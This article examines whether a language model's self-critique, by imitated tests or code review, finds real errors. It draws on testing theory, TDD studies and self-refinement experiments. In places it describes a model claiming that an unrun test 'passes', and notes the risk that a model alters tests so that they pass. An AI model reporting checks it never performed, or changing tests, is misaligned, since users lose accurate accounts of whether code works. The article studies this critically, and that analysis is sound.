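# Self-critique in language models: whether imitated tests and code reviews find real errors

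## Software tests, code review and self-critique: the background

In work on language models, self-critique is a model's assessment of its own output, usually followed by a revision. A language model is a program that continues text. People who use one to write software often ask it to check that software the way programmers do, by writing tests or reviewing the code. The model then produces text that reads like a test report or a reviewer's comments, sometimes without having done a real check. To tell whether it did one, a reader needs to know what tests and reviews involve and how well they work when people do them.

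### A test and its oracle

A software test runs a piece of code on a chosen input and compares the result with the result the code ought to give. Take a small function, in the programming language Python, that should report whether a year is a leap year:

```python
def is_leap(year):
    return year % 4 == 0
```

The expression `year % 4` is the remainder after division by four, so the function returns True for every fourth year. An assertion is a statement that stops the program with an error if the statement is false. One assertion is enough for a test:

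```python
assert is_leap(1900) == False
```

In the Gregorian calendar, a century year is a leap year only if it is divisible by 400, so 1900 was not a leap year. The function returns True for 1900, but the assertion requires False, so the test fails and exposes a real fault.

*The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, describes testing as stimulating a system and observing its response. Here the stimulus is 1900 and the response is True. Judging whether the function is correct also requires a test oracle, which is whatever determines the correct result of a test. In this case, it is the False on the right of the assertion. Barr and colleagues compare practical oracles with an ideal "ground truth" oracle, which always gives the right answer but which they admit nobody can know except in trivial cases. A practical oracle may come from a formal specification or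 an earlier version of the program, but in most industrial testing it comes from a person who knows what the program is for. Some faults need hardly any oracle, since a crash is wrong whatever the output should have been.

In a 1981 passage reproduced on the testing site DevelopSense, the computer scientist William Howden called the oracle an "external mechanism" for checking output, and gave tables and hand-calculated values among his examples. It matters that the oracle is external, because a programmer who writes both the code and the test can make the same mistake in both. If she believes that every fourth year is a leap year, without exception, she will write the function above and then the test `assert is_leap(1900) == True`, which will pass. This is called error propagation, because the tests repeat the fault they should have caught. Running the test more often or on a better machine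 would not help, since the computer already runs it correctly.

### Why programmers want to see a test fail

In test-driven development (TDD), programmers write the test before the code. A programmer who wants the function to handle century years first writes the assertion about 1900 and runs it. It fails ("red"). She then writes just enough code to make it pass ("green") and tidies the code without changing what it does, a step that *Algorithm-driven Development* (2026) and other accounts of the cycle call "refactor". She repeats the cycle for each new requirement.

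The red step, in which a programmer runs a new test before writing the feature, can expose a faulty test. A test of a missing feature should fail, but the assertion `is_leap(1900) == is_leap(1900)` passes whatever the function does, and a test in a misnamed file can't fail if the test runner never picks it up. Mark Seemann, writing on his ploeh blog in January 2026, compares the red step to an experiment in which the programmer predicts that the new test will fail, and a failure supports the belief that the test responds to the feature. A programmer who adds tests to finished code skips this step and sees only passes. In that case, Seemann recommends deliberately breaking the code, watching the test fail, and then undoing the change.

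A test can also go red for reasons that have nothing to do with leap years, such as a mistyped function name. *TDD inside the agent loop* (2026), an article from the software consultancy Thoughtworks, points out that a failing test proves something only if somebody checks why it failed. A red result also does not show that the oracle is correct. If our mistaken programmer starts with a correct leap-year function, her assertion that 1900 is a leap year will go red. Following the procedure exactly, she will then change the function until the test goes green, which puts a fault into working code.

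### How well TDD works for people

The evidence for test-driven development is more mixed than its reputation suggests. In *The Effects of Test-Driven Development on External Quality and Productivity* (2013), Rafique and Misic pooled 27 studies and found a small positive effect on quality and little or no effect on productivity. In the industrial studies, the quality gain and the productivity loss were both much larger.

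*A Family of Experiments on Test-Driven Development* (Santos, Vegas and colleagues, 2020) reports 12 controlled experiments with 411 participants at eight universities and four companies. All the participants were new to test-driven development (TDD). They had two and a half hours for each small task, such as scoring a game of bowling. In the comparison condition, they worked in the same short cycles but wrote each test after the code rather than before it. The experimenters then ran every program against a set of hidden tests and measured quality as the percentage passed. TDD scored 7.06 points lower than the test-last condition, with a 95% confidence interval from 14.47 points lower to 0.35 points higher, so the difference was not statistically significant. In most of the experiments, the average program passed between a quarter and a half of the hidden tests with either method.

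Santos and colleagues tabulate earlier studies, whose results range from 39% worse with TDD to 267% better. The favourable studies tend to be long case studies of professional teams, and they mostly compare TDD with "waterfall" development, in which programmers write the whole system before testing any of it. One of these followed teams at IBM and Microsoft. *TDFlow* (2025), a paper on automated TDD, cites it as finding up to 90% lower defect density with TDD and up to 35% more development time. *TDFlow* also cites a trial with 24 professional engineers in which the TDD group's code scored 18% higher on functional tests and took 16% longer to write.

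Santos and colleagues suggest that the benefit may come from working in short cycles, which their test-last condition also used and waterfall lacks. They also suggest that TDD may help only after months of practice, which experiments with novices cannot rule out. The order of the steps is the easiest part of TDD to imitate, but it is not the part with the strongest evidence of a benefit. The experimenters used their own oracle, rather than the participants' tests, to judge whether the participants' programs worked.

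### Code review

Code review is the reading of a proposed change to find faults before the team accepts it. Bacchelli and Bird's *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review* (2013) specifies in its definition that developers other than the author do the inspecting. This separation matters for much the same reason as an external oracle does. An author who has never heard of the century rule for leap years can reread `year % 4 == 0` ten times and find it correct each time, because she still holds the belief that led her to write it. A colleague may hold the same false belief, but he did not get it from the code. The goal is an independent check, meaning one whose mistakes are no more likely where the work itself is mistaken, and a second person only approximates this.

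Bacchelli and Bird studied code review at Microsoft by observing and interviewing 17 developers, surveying 165 managers and 873 programmers, and classifying 570 review comments. Finding defects was the leading motive for 44% of managers and 44% of programmers. But only 78 of the comments (14%) were about defects, while 29% were about improvements such as making code more readable or removing unused code. Most of the defects were small logic errors. Interviewees described the typical defect found in review as a corner case that the code's author had not considered. A leap-year function that gives the wrong answer for 1900 is an example.

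These percentages describe what reviewers comment on. They do not measure the share of faults that review catches, since nobody knows how many faults the changes contained. The study does suggest that reviewers are limited by how well they understand the code. Of the surveyed programmers, 91% said that unfamiliar files take longer to review, and 82% said that reviewers who know the files give different feedback, mostly deeper and more detailed. Reviewers who don't know the code comment on formatting, so the useful reviewer is someone other than the author who knows the code.

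Reading code also has limits. Seemann, who favours code review, reports that he has judged plenty of code correct and later found defects in it.

### Coverage and mutation score

The most common measure of test quality is coverage, the share of the code's lines that run when the tests run. A test cannot find a fault in a line that it never executes, but executing a line does not show that the line is correct. For example, the single assertion `is_leap(2024) == True` runs the only line in the function's body, so coverage is 100%, but it does not detect the century fault.

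Mutation score is a stricter measure. A tool introduces small faults into the program, one at a time, and reruns the tests on each altered copy, or "mutant". If any test fails, the suite has "killed" the mutant, and the mutation score is the share of mutants killed. If the tool changes the 4 in `is_leap` to a 2, the test on 2024 still passes, so the mutant survives. Adding `assert is_leap(2022) == False` kills it, because 2022 is divisible by 2 and the mutant treats it as a leap year. Researchers try to leave out of the count any mutants that behave exactly like the original, such as one that replaces `== 0` with `<= 0`, which gives the same answer for every year.

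Coverage and mutation score can differ in practice. Santos and colleagues report that the hidden test sets for their two main tasks ran every statement of a reference program but had mutation scores of 82% and 94%. In the small trial behind *TDD inside the agent loop*, where a language model wrote both code and tests, suites with 100% coverage had mutation scores between about 81% and 90%.

Researchers disagree about how well coverage predicts fault detection. Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014), in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, drew 31,000 random test suites from the existing tests of five large Java programs and measured how many mutants each suite killed. Among suites with the same number of tests, coverage and effectiveness had only a low to moderate correlation. Chen, Gopinath and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection,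 Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size*, argue that experimenters should not hold suite size fixed, because suites grow as programmers cover more code. Using 231 real faults, they show that suites with higher coverage find more faults. Suites built to kill mutants found still more, but were also substantially larger. So coverage gives some information about fault detection. The argument from `is_leap(2024)` holds either way, since it needs only one fully covered function with a fault in it.

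A high mutation score shows that the tests respond to changes in the code, but not whether their expected values are right, because the tool takes the existing program as its reference. For example, the mistaken assertion `is_leap(1900) == True` passes on the faulty function and kills the mutant in which `==` becomes `!=`, so it raises the score just as a correct assertion would.

### The self-critique loop

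A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for every possible next token, given all the text in its context: the user's request, the model's own output so far, and anything other software has inserted. The system picks one token from that distribution, adds it to the context, and repeats the process. The model's learned parameters stay fixed throughout. When the model comments on its own answer, it is therefore continuing a text that normally includes that answer.

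The self-critique loop has three steps, which are to answer, critique and revise. Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *SELF-REFINE*, write it as an algorithm, which in a slightly simplified notation, with *M* for the model and *x* for the request, comes to this:

- answer: *y*₀ = *M*(*x*)
- critique: *c*ₜ = *M*(*x*, *y*ₜ)
- revision: *y*ₜ₊₁ = *M*(*x*, *y*₀, *c*₀, …, *y*ₜ, *c*ₜ)

The loop ends after a set number of rounds or when the critique lists nothing more to fix. Every line uses the same *M*, and the brackets contain only the user's request, the fixed instructions for each step, and text that *M* wrote. The loop receives no outside information about whether the answer is correct.

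The critique may still be useful. A model that writes `year % 4 == 0` in answer to a quick request may well have learned the century rule from its training text, and the question "what happens in 1900?" may prompt it to apply that rule. The critique then uses knowledge that the model had but didn't use in its first answer. A user can also ask for the review in a new conversation that contains only the function, not the exchange that produced it. This is closer to asking a colleague to review the code, except that the reviewer has the same training as the author.

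### Three checks on one function

Suppose a model has written the faulty `is_leap` and a user asks it to make sure the function works. The model may base its reply on any of three procedures.

The model may state that "the function correctly identifies leap years" without any test. This statement may come from a careful reading of the code, but it is based only on the model's own judgment.

The model may instead write a test and predict its result. It writes the line `assert is_leap(1900) == False` and adds that the test passes. A computer could run this test, and the oracle is correct, but no computer has run it. "Passes" is therefore a prediction, and here it is wrong. To predict correctly, the model would have had to work out that 1900 is divisible by four, so the function returns True and the assertion fails. Both this procedure and the bare statement are simulated verification, meaning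 text that has the form of a check but whose verdict comes from the model alone.

The model may also write a test and have a computer run it. The Python interpreter then produces the result, such as the value True or an error message, which enters the model's context. This result is external feedback, meaning information about correctness that the model did not produce. Other examples are a compiler error, the result of a human-written test and the result from a proof checker.

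| What the model does | Who supplies the expected result | Who supplies the actual result | Who gives the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| States that the code is right | Nobody | Nobody | The model |
| Writes a test and predicts its result | The model | The model | The model |
| Writes a test and a computer runs it | The model | The computer | The computer, by comparing its result with the model's expected one |

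As the table shows, executing a test removes one source of error, the model's guess about what its code does. The model still chooses the input, and if it tests only 2024, the run will reveal nothing about century years. The model also supplies the expected value, and if it writes True for 1900, a wrong answer will pass. A crash counts against the code whatever the model expected. Otherwise, an executed test compares what the code does with what the model thinks it should do, and only the code's behavior comes from outside the model.

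In a transcript, a test that a model only predicts will pass can look like one that was run and passed, since both appear as a test followed by a report of success. Seemann imagines an extreme case, a program that appears to test a system but has no connection to it. Someone who saw only the report could not distinguish it from the report of a real test run.

### Detection rate and false-alarm rate

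All of these checks, simulated or executed, either flag a piece of work as wrong or let it through, and an experimenter can count these results. The detection rate is the share of wrong outputs that a check flags. The false-alarm rate is the share of correct outputs that it flags. Judging a check requires both rates, because it could reach a 100% detection rate by flagging everything or avoid all false alarms by approving everything.

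In a batch of 100 programs, 30 of them wrong, a check that approves every program is right in 70 cases but finds no errors. A check that flags half of the wrong programs and half of the right ones raises 50 flags, 15 of them correct. That is 30%, the same as the proportion of wrong programs in the batch, so a flag gives the user no information. A check with a 60% detection rate and a 20% false-alarm rate flags 18 wrong programs and 14 right ones. Its flags are informative because a flagged program is wrong 56% of the time, compared with 30% for the whole batch. Executed tests can also raise false alarms. For example, a test that asserts 1900 is a leap year fails on a correct leap-year function.

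The detection and false-alarm rates correspond to soundness and completeness in Barr and colleagues' survey. They call an oracle sound if everything it accepts is correct, which means a detection rate of 100%, and complete if it accepts everything correct, which means a false-alarm rate of zero. They add that no test oracle can in general be both. If an oracle's verdicts are partly random, as a language model's usually are, they require it to do better than a fair coin by a definite margin, so that repeated sampling can bring the user as close to certainty as needed. This condition must hold for each item under test, not just on average. If a model accepts the faulty `is_leap` nine times out of ten, sampling a hundred more verdicts will only make the wrong answer look more certain.

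Self-critique is therefore informative only if it flags wrong work more often than correct work. Otherwise the flags are noise, however closely the accompanying text resembles a test log or a review. The size of the difference matters too, and whether revision helps also depends on how often the model fixes wrong work and how often it introduces errors into correct work. To measure the difference, an experimenter must learn which outputs were wrong from a source other than the check being tested.

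## Theoretical arguments: when an imitated check can find errors

Theoretical arguments about a language model's check of its own answers concern where the check would get its information, and how often it must flag wrong answers and how rarely right ones before it is worth acting on. Only experiments can measure those two rates. Some arguments suggest that such a check can find errors and others suggest that it can't, but much of the disagreement arises because the two sides are considering different errors.

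### Why a second look might find an error

Checking an answer is often easier than producing it. A Sudoku may take an hour to solve, but anybody can confirm in a minute or two that each row, column and block of the finished grid contains every digit from 1 to 9. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, and computer scientists know of no quick way to solve the hardest problems in it. If language models showed the same asymmetry, a model that often fails to produce a right answer might still recognise a wrong one.

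For programs, checking is easier than producing only when the aim is to find a fault, not to show that there are none. One year that `is_leap` gets wrong is enough to show that the function is faulty, and working out the right answer for 1900 takes less effort than writing a correct function. To certify a program, a checker has to cover every possible input. *Grading the Graders* (Yin, 2026), a single-author preprint on what verification schemes guarantee, calls this problem a "completeness blind spot", because a checker can confirm the proposed cases without showing that none were missed.

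How easily a model can find errors also depends on the task. Yu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Verifying Reflection Helps Transformers with CoT Reasoning*, trained very small models to solve Sudoku puzzles and multiply integers step by step ("CoT" is "chain of thought", the intermediate steps a model writes before its answer). They point out that a wrong Sudoku grid can break an explicit rule, so the error is visible in the grid. To find an error in a half-finished multiplication, the checker has to recalculate the earlier steps, which is about as much work as doing them the first time.

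Another reason for optimism is that a model's training text is full of test files, bug reports and review comments. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable AI Needs to Externalize Implicit Knowledge*, argue that models learn habits from such material that no expert wrote down as rules, including recognising when to reconsider. They add that models also learn bad habits from it, because training rewards matching patterns without separating elegant solutions from hacky workarounds. They also note that programmers document their interfaces but not their debugging. A code repository usually keeps the finished test but not the failed run before it, so a model probably sees far more examples of completed checks than of somebody carrying one out.

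A second pass also asks the model where the function fails, which prompts text about exceptions rather than the code that usually follows a request for a function. Asking about 1900 may therefore bring out the century rule for leap years. The second pass also gives the model more computation. A model does a roughly fixed amount of computation per token, so writing out the division of 1900 by 4 lets it do more before it answers than saying "correct" or "incorrect" at once.

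### Why the same model might miss it again

The standard objection to self-critique is that nothing in the loop, including the model's own verdict, adds outside information. Liu and colleagues raise this objection against several methods, including self-consistency, which samples many answers and keeps the most common one. They say these methods measure "internal model states" rather than agreement with the truth. If training has consistently taught the model an error, every sample will repeat it.

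A model's critique of its own work can be useful even though it adds no new information. Multiplying two large numbers adds no information to the numbers either, yet a person who did not know the product learns something from the result. Without new information, however, the model cannot correct a mistake that it makes whenever the subject comes up.

Whether a second look can catch an error depends partly on whether the error is a slip or a misreading. In a slip, the model has the relevant knowledge but fails to apply it. For example, it can state the century rule for leap years but still writes `year % 4 == 0`. A second look can catch this. In a misreading, the model consistently misunderstands the facts or the request. Suppose a hotel asks for a function that counts the days of a stay, and means to include the day of departure. If the model interprets the request as excluding that day,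 its code and tests will both use the shorter count, and its review will find that they agree. Reviewing the code in a fresh context will not help if the request itself leads the model to the same misreading.

Yin draws a related distinction between sources that are external to a model and sources that are independent of it. Yin considers a second language model external but not independent, because it shares the mechanism that produces the errors, and so ranks its verdict no higher than the first model's own claim to have checked the work. This ranking is reasonable as a claim about what the checks can guarantee, but it is too strict about how much information they provide. Two models may share many errors without sharing all of them, and the second model's check is useful to the extent that their errors differ.

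Yin also reports a case in which the checker gave the right verdict on all 42 of its unit cases. However, the language model under examination had to split each problem into parts for the checker and gave it the wrong parts, so the checker judged the wrong questions, though it judged them correctly.

### Kambhampati's case for external critics

Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist who works on automated planning, argues that language models imitate the form of reasoning and cannot be relied on to judge whether reasoning is correct. In *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (2024), he describes what they do as "universal approximate retrieval", in which a model reconstructs, word by word, something that resembles its training text. This often produces right answers. He contrasts such retrieval with principled reasoning, in which the reasoner can show from first principles that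 a hunch is correct.

Kambhampati's main evidence comes from disguising familiar problems. Blocks World is a classic planning puzzle about stacking blocks in a required order. His group kept the puzzle's structure but renamed its objects and actions, a change that makes no difference to conventional planning software. *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) reports that Claude 3 Opus, without a worked example, solved 356 of 600 ordinary problems and none of the 600 disguised ones. GPT-4 solved 210 ordinary problems and 1 disguised one. A system that reasoned from the puzzle's rules should not have done so much worse when only the names changed.

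Kambhampati and colleagues use this account to reject the claim that checking is easier. The complexity of a problem class describes algorithms that are guaranteed to solve the problem. A model that retrieves a plausible verdict is not running such an algorithm, so the complexity of checking does not affect whether its verdict is right. They see no advance reason to expect even relevant critiques from a model unless it was trained on "corrections data" as well as correct data. They also cite their own laboratory's experiments, including those of Stechly and colleagues, in which self-critique made results worse.

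One proposed explanation for other researchers' more positive reports is that some of their studies used tasks like essay writing, where nobody can say for certain whether the critique helped. In other studies, a simulator or the computer's operating system checked the model's work, but the researchers credited the model.

Their remedy is a loop called LLM-Modulo. The model proposes a plan, a bank of critics examines it, and a controller turns their objections into a new prompt for the model's next attempt. The critics that judge correctness, called hard critics, must be external, such as unit tests (tests of single small parts of a program). Language models may critique only style. With a plan-checking program called VAL as the critic, a language model's success rate rose to 82% in ordinary Blocks World within 15 rounds, but only to about 10% in the disguised version. VAL can stop the loop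 from accepting a bad plan, but the loop still depends on the model to propose a good one.

The argument from retrieval supports the claim that a model's verdict is not guaranteed to be correct, but the verdict can still be informative. For example, a model that merely retrieves the sentence "century years are leap years only if divisible by 400" while reading `is_leap` will flag a real fault, whether or not that counts as reasoning. The condition about corrections data matters more for code than for stacking blocks, because public code histories contain many bug reports with fixes attached.

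The Blocks World figures are for models from 2023 and 2024. Developers have since trained "reasoning models" to write long traces before they answer. According to *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026), longer traces correlate with better scores on some benchmarks, but researchers still dispute whether the traces are logically valid, and there is evidence that training even on traces with invalid content can improve performance. A better final answer is therefore weak evidence that the steps written as checks actually checked anything.

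The source of the critics also poses a difficulty for the LLM-Modulo proposal. Kambhampati and colleagues allow a language model to help write them, and in a travel-planning trial a model successfully wrote several. In their scheme, human experts correct the model's description of the task before a critic relies on it. Without that step, only the execution of a model-written unit test is external to the model, so the test should not count as a hard critic.

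### Tests that nobody has seen fail

Mark Seemann raises a similar worry about software practice in a January 2026 post on the ploeh blog. He argues that asking a language model to add tests to finished code produces "tests as ceremony". A programmer who receives a batch of passing tests has skipped the red step, in which each test must first fail, and so lacks the evidence it provides that the tests respond to the code. He likens this to cargo-cult programming, in which programmers follow the steps of a method without understanding why it works.

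His earlier post, *How do you know that your code works?* (ploeh blog, 2025), adds that a test written after the code may not test the part of the program it seems to cover, or may record an existing bug as the expected behaviour and so protect it from being fixed later.

Seemann considers test-driven development by a model sound if a person reviews each test, sees it fail, lets the model write the code, confirms that the model has not altered the test to make it pass, and reviews the change. He objects to the fast loop, in which the model does everything and the person sees only the test status switching between red and green. He regards this as writing tests after the code "with extra ceremony".

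"Ceremony" is too harsh a word for a loop that automatically enforces the failing step. Suppose a separate program, which the model cannot edit, runs each new test on the old code and rejects any test that passes. It then locks the test file, waits for the model's change and runs everything again. Finally, it breaks the new code on purpose and checks that the test fails. This would expose both `is_leap(1900) == is_leap(1900)` and the fake test program that Seemann imagines, since a program with no connection to the code would not react when the code breaks. Seemann's account of tests as experiments does not require a human to observe these steps, because a prediction of failure is just as falsifiable when a machine records the outcome.

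The automated step, like the red step when a person follows it, doesn't check whether the expected value is correct. If `is_leap` is still an empty function that returns nothing, the incorrect assertion that 1900 is a leap year fails, and so does the correct assertion that it isn't. The model then writes code to satisfy whichever assertion it chose, and deliberately damaging that code can make either one fail again.

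Unlike the automated step, a person who reads the test has a belief about 1900 that she did not get from the model. Seemann proposes an alternative in which the programmer writes the tests and the model writes the code, so the expected values come more directly from outside the model. He doubts that it will catch on, since most people dislike writing tests.

### What one round of critique does to accuracy

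Five rates determine the effect of acting on a model's verdicts, however the model reaches them. Let *a* be the share of first answers that are right. The check has detection rate *m* and false-alarm rate *f*, and the model revises every flagged answer. Let *r* be the chance that revision repairs a flagged wrong answer, and *k* the chance that a flagged right answer stays right.

Wrong answers make up a share 1 − *a* of the total. The check flags a fraction *m* of them and revision repairs a fraction *r* of those, which is a gain of (1 − *a*)*mr*. Right answers make up a share *a*. The check flags a fraction *f* of them and revision spoils a fraction 1 − *k* of those, which is a loss of *af*(1 − *k*). One round therefore changes accuracy by

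(1 − *a*)*mr* − *af*(1 − *k*)

Take a check with *m* = 0.5 and *f* = 0.1, and a model with *r* = 0.4 and *k* = 0.5:

| Initial accuracy | Answers repaired | Answers spoiled | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 in 100 | 2.5 in 100 | +7.5 points |
| 80% | 4 in 100 | 4 in 100 | 0 |
| 90% | 2 in 100 | 4.5 in 100 | −2.5 points |

The check is equally good in all three rows, flagging wrong answers five times as often as right ones. Revision still lowers accuracy in the last row, because most of the model's answers were already right and revision can spoil them. With these values of *m*, *r* and *k*, a model that is right 90% of the time gains from revision only if the false-alarm rate is below about 4.4%. The table shows that an informative check is not enough to make revision worthwhile. It does not prove that better models gain less from self-critique, since in practice the rates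 may improve along with the model. In the last row, a user would do better to have a person review the flagged answers than to let the model revise them.

The result also depends on what the model does after a flag. Suppose it discards the flagged answer and makes a completely fresh attempt, which is right with the usual probability *a*. Then *r* and *k* both equal *a*, and the formula reduces to *a*(1 − *a*)(*m* − *f*), which is positive whenever *m* is greater than *f*. At 80% accuracy, the same check yields a gain of 6.4 points instead of nothing.

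The calculation assumes that a fresh attempt at a question the model has just failed is as likely to succeed as an attempt at any other question. This is true if the failure was a random slip, but not if the model misread the question. If the model always gets some questions right and always gets the rest wrong, new attempts won't correct any of its errors, however good the check is.

### What a passing verdict is worth

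Often the user does not ask for a revision and only wants to know how far to trust an answer that has passed. Imagine 1,000 answers, of which 800 are right. A check with *m* = 0.5 and *f* = 0.1 passes 720 of the right answers and 100 of the 200 wrong ones. Of the 820 answers that pass, 720 are right, so the user's confidence should rise from 80% to about 88%. In general, the probability that an answer is right, given that it passed, is

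*a*(1 − *f*) / [*a*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *a*)(1 − *m*)]

If *m* equals *f*, the expression reduces to *a*, and confidence stays at 80% however long or favorable the check's report is. Kambhampati wants an external critic to guarantee the opposite extreme, a detection rate of 100%, which is soundness in Barr and colleagues' sense.

### A weak check with unlimited retries

Yu and colleagues prove that a check can be useful without meeting Kambhampati's demanding standard. In their model of reasoning, a problem takes *n* steps. The language model proposes a step and then labels it right or wrong. If it labels the step wrong, it discards it and tries again from the same position; otherwise it moves on. Let μ be the probability that a proposed step is right, given that all earlier steps were right. Without checking, the language model solves the whole problem with probability μⁿ.

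With checking, the formula for a passing verdict gives the probability that an accepted step is right, with μ in place of *a*, and the model needs *n* right steps in a row. Yu and colleagues write *e*₋ for the chance of rejecting a right step, which is the false-alarm rate *f*, and *e*₊ for the chance of accepting a wrong one, which is 1 − *m*. They prove (Theorem 1) that checking does not lower accuracy if and only if *e*₋ + *e*₊ ≤ 1, which is equivalent to *f* ≤ *m*. Accuracy strictly rises when *f* < *m*, so the verifier only has to be better than guessing.

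For a ten-step problem with μ = 0.8, the chance of success without checking is about 11%. A check with *m* = 0.5 and *f* = 0.1 raises it to 27%. Even a very poor check, with *m* = 0.6 and *f* = 0.5, raises it to 16%, though its false alarms add many attempts. Yu and colleagues calculate that a successful run takes an average of about 12 attempts with the better check and about 21 with the poorer one.

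The theorem also covers a method in which the model gives up on a position after a set number of rejected attempts and reconsiders the previous step. On long enough problems, this works better than simple retrying if the limit on attempts is not too low and the model rejects steps more often from wrong positions than from correct ones. Sudoku suits this method because the errors in a wrong grid tend to be visible.

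All this rests on assumptions that a coding assistant is unlikely to satisfy:

- The model has an unlimited budget for retries.
- Each accepted step brings the problem exactly one step closer to an answer, and once the model has accepted a wrong step, moving forward can never lead to a right answer.
- The rates μ, *m* and *f* are the same at every step and on every attempt.
- A false alarm costs nothing but time, since the model returns to the position it was in before.

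In the self-critique loop that Madaan and colleagues describe, the rejected answer and the criticism of it stay in the model's context, so the next attempt is not independent of them. *Verify to Amplify* (2026), a theoretical paper on learned verifiers, constructs a case in which false alarms do as much harm as possible. The model proposes a right step or a wrong one with equal probability. If the verifier rejects the wrong step, the model produces the right one, but if it rejects the right step, all the model's later output is useless. The paper uses this case to prove a limit on learning, not to describe real systems, but it shows how much of Theorem 1 depends on false alarms being harmless.

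Yu and colleagues relax the assumption of constant rates in an appendix. A model that has already failed at a position probably handles it badly, so its chance of proposing and accepting a right step there should fall with each attempt. They prove that checking still helps if the false-alarm rate on the first attempt is below *d*(1 − μ)*m*, where *m* is now the lowest detection rate on any attempt. The factor *d* is the smallest ratio of the chance of proposing and accepting a right step on one attempt to that chance on the previous attempt. With μ = 0.8, *m* = 0.5 and *d* = 0.5, the limit on the false-alarm rate is 5%, compared with 50% in Theorem 1. Checking may still help above that limit, but the proof no longer guarantees it.

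### Errors that every check repeats

A user who distrusts one check may ask for three. If each check catches 80% of errors and the checks are independent, all three miss an error only 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8% of the time. But if 60% of the errors are misreadings that every check repeats, and each check independently catches 80% of the rest, three checks miss all of the misreadings and 0.8% of the other errors, or about 60% of the total.

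Part of that difference arises because the second kind of check is weaker to begin with, catching only 32% of all errors. The last column of the table removes this part by giving the independent checks the same 32%:

| Number of checks | Errors missed, 60% of them shared | Errors missed by independent checks that each catch 80% | Errors missed by independent checks that each catch 32% |
|---|---|---|---|
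| 1 | 68% | 20% | 68% |
| 3 | 60.3% | 0.8% | 31% |
| 10 | 60.0% | under 0.001% | 2% |

Weak checks combine into a strong one if they are independent, but if they share errors, almost all of the benefit comes from the first one or two. Requiring an answer to pass more checks can even make the accepted answers slightly less reliable. Suppose that 80% of answers are right and that each check wrongly rejects a random 10% of the right ones. With the shared misreadings, an answer that passes one check is right 84% of the time, and one that passes three is right 83% of the time. Reliability falls because the extra checks reject more right answers, while the misreadings always pass.

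Independence is hard to achieve even with separate people. Some designers of safety-critical systems have proposed N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program from one specification and the system takes a majority vote of the outputs. The method works best if the versions fail independently. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether they do in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). Programmers at two universities independently wrote 27 versions of a program from one specification, and the experimenters ran each version on a million test cases. The individual programs were very reliable, but more than one failed on the same test case substantially more often than would be expected if their failures were independent.

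Two programs' failures can be correlated even if neither program copies the other, because some inputs are harder than others. If each program fails on 1% of inputs and the failures are independent, both fail on 0.01% of inputs. If all the failures instead fall within a difficult 2% of inputs, where each program independently fails half the time, both fail on 0.5% of inputs, which is 50 times as many.

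Knight and Leveson's programmers shared a specification and, presumably, some of their education. A model that checks its own code has the same specification, training and parameters as when it wrote the code, so its errors probably overlap more, although an experiment on people cannot measure how much more. Experimenters have to test the model on its own errors to find out, because a model may be good at finding faults that somebody else planted and still miss most of its own.

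## Experiments in which a model judges its own answer and nothing is run

Two well-known 2023 experiments on self-critique seemed to contradict each other. Madaan and colleagues reported that their self-critique loop, Self-Refine, raised scores by about 20 percentage points on average over seven tasks. Later that year, Huang, Chen and colleagues found in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* that similar loops made models less accurate on arithmetic and general-knowledge questions. Both groups tested versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and they got much more similar results on overlapping tasks than their differing conclusions suggest.

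### What Self-Refine improved

Madaan and colleagues let each model criticise and revise its output for up to four rounds. GPT-4 scored as follows:

| Task | Measure | First output | After the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replying in a dialogue | Judges' preference | 25.4% | 74.6% |
| Reversing the sentiment of a review | Judges' preference | 3.8% | 36.2% |
| Writing text that uses 20–30 given concepts | Concepts included | 15.0% | 45.0% |
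| Making code readable | Variables with suitable names, as judged by GPT-4 | 27.4% | 56.2% |
| Inventing acronyms | Judges' preference | 30.4% | 56.0% |
| Making code faster | Programs improved | 27.3% | 36.0% |
| Maths word problems | Problems solved | 92.9% | 93.1% |

The dialogue figures add up to 100% because they are the shares of head-to-head comparisons that each version won. Judges preferred the revised reply about three times as often as the original, which is a large effect. The 20-point average mixes this gap in preference with results like those in the maths row, which shows a change in the share of problems solved.

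On the maths problems, which have fixed right answers, the loop produced almost no gain. Madaan and colleagues attribute this to the model's poor detection of its own errors. On 94% of the problems, ChatGPT's feedback on its own solution was that everything looked good. It had solved only about 75% of them, so even if every answer it flagged was wrong, it caught only about 24% of its wrong answers. When an outside source told the model whether its answer was wrong, the gain rose to more than five points.

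On other tasks, the content of the criticism affected the scores. In sentiment reversal, ChatGPT scored 43.2% with specific feedback, 31.2% with generic feedback and zero when it revised without any. The differences were smaller in code optimisation, where the same three conditions gave 27.5%, 26.0% and 24.8%.

### Taking away the answer key

Earlier studies had reported large gains from self-critique on reasoning questions too. Huang and colleagues noticed that some of these studies used the answer key to decide when to stop, so the model could not change a correct answer. They tested self-critique with and without the key on 1,319 school maths problems from GSM8K, 1,221 multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge from CommonSenseQA, and 100 questions from HotpotQA that require combining several facts. GPT-3.5 answered all of them, while the other models answered random samples of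 200 from each of the two larger sets. Each model answered, reviewed its answer and answered again, for at most two rounds.

| Model and questions | First answer | Two rounds with the answer key | Two rounds without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0% | 29.0% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
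| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0% | 59.0% | 43.0% |

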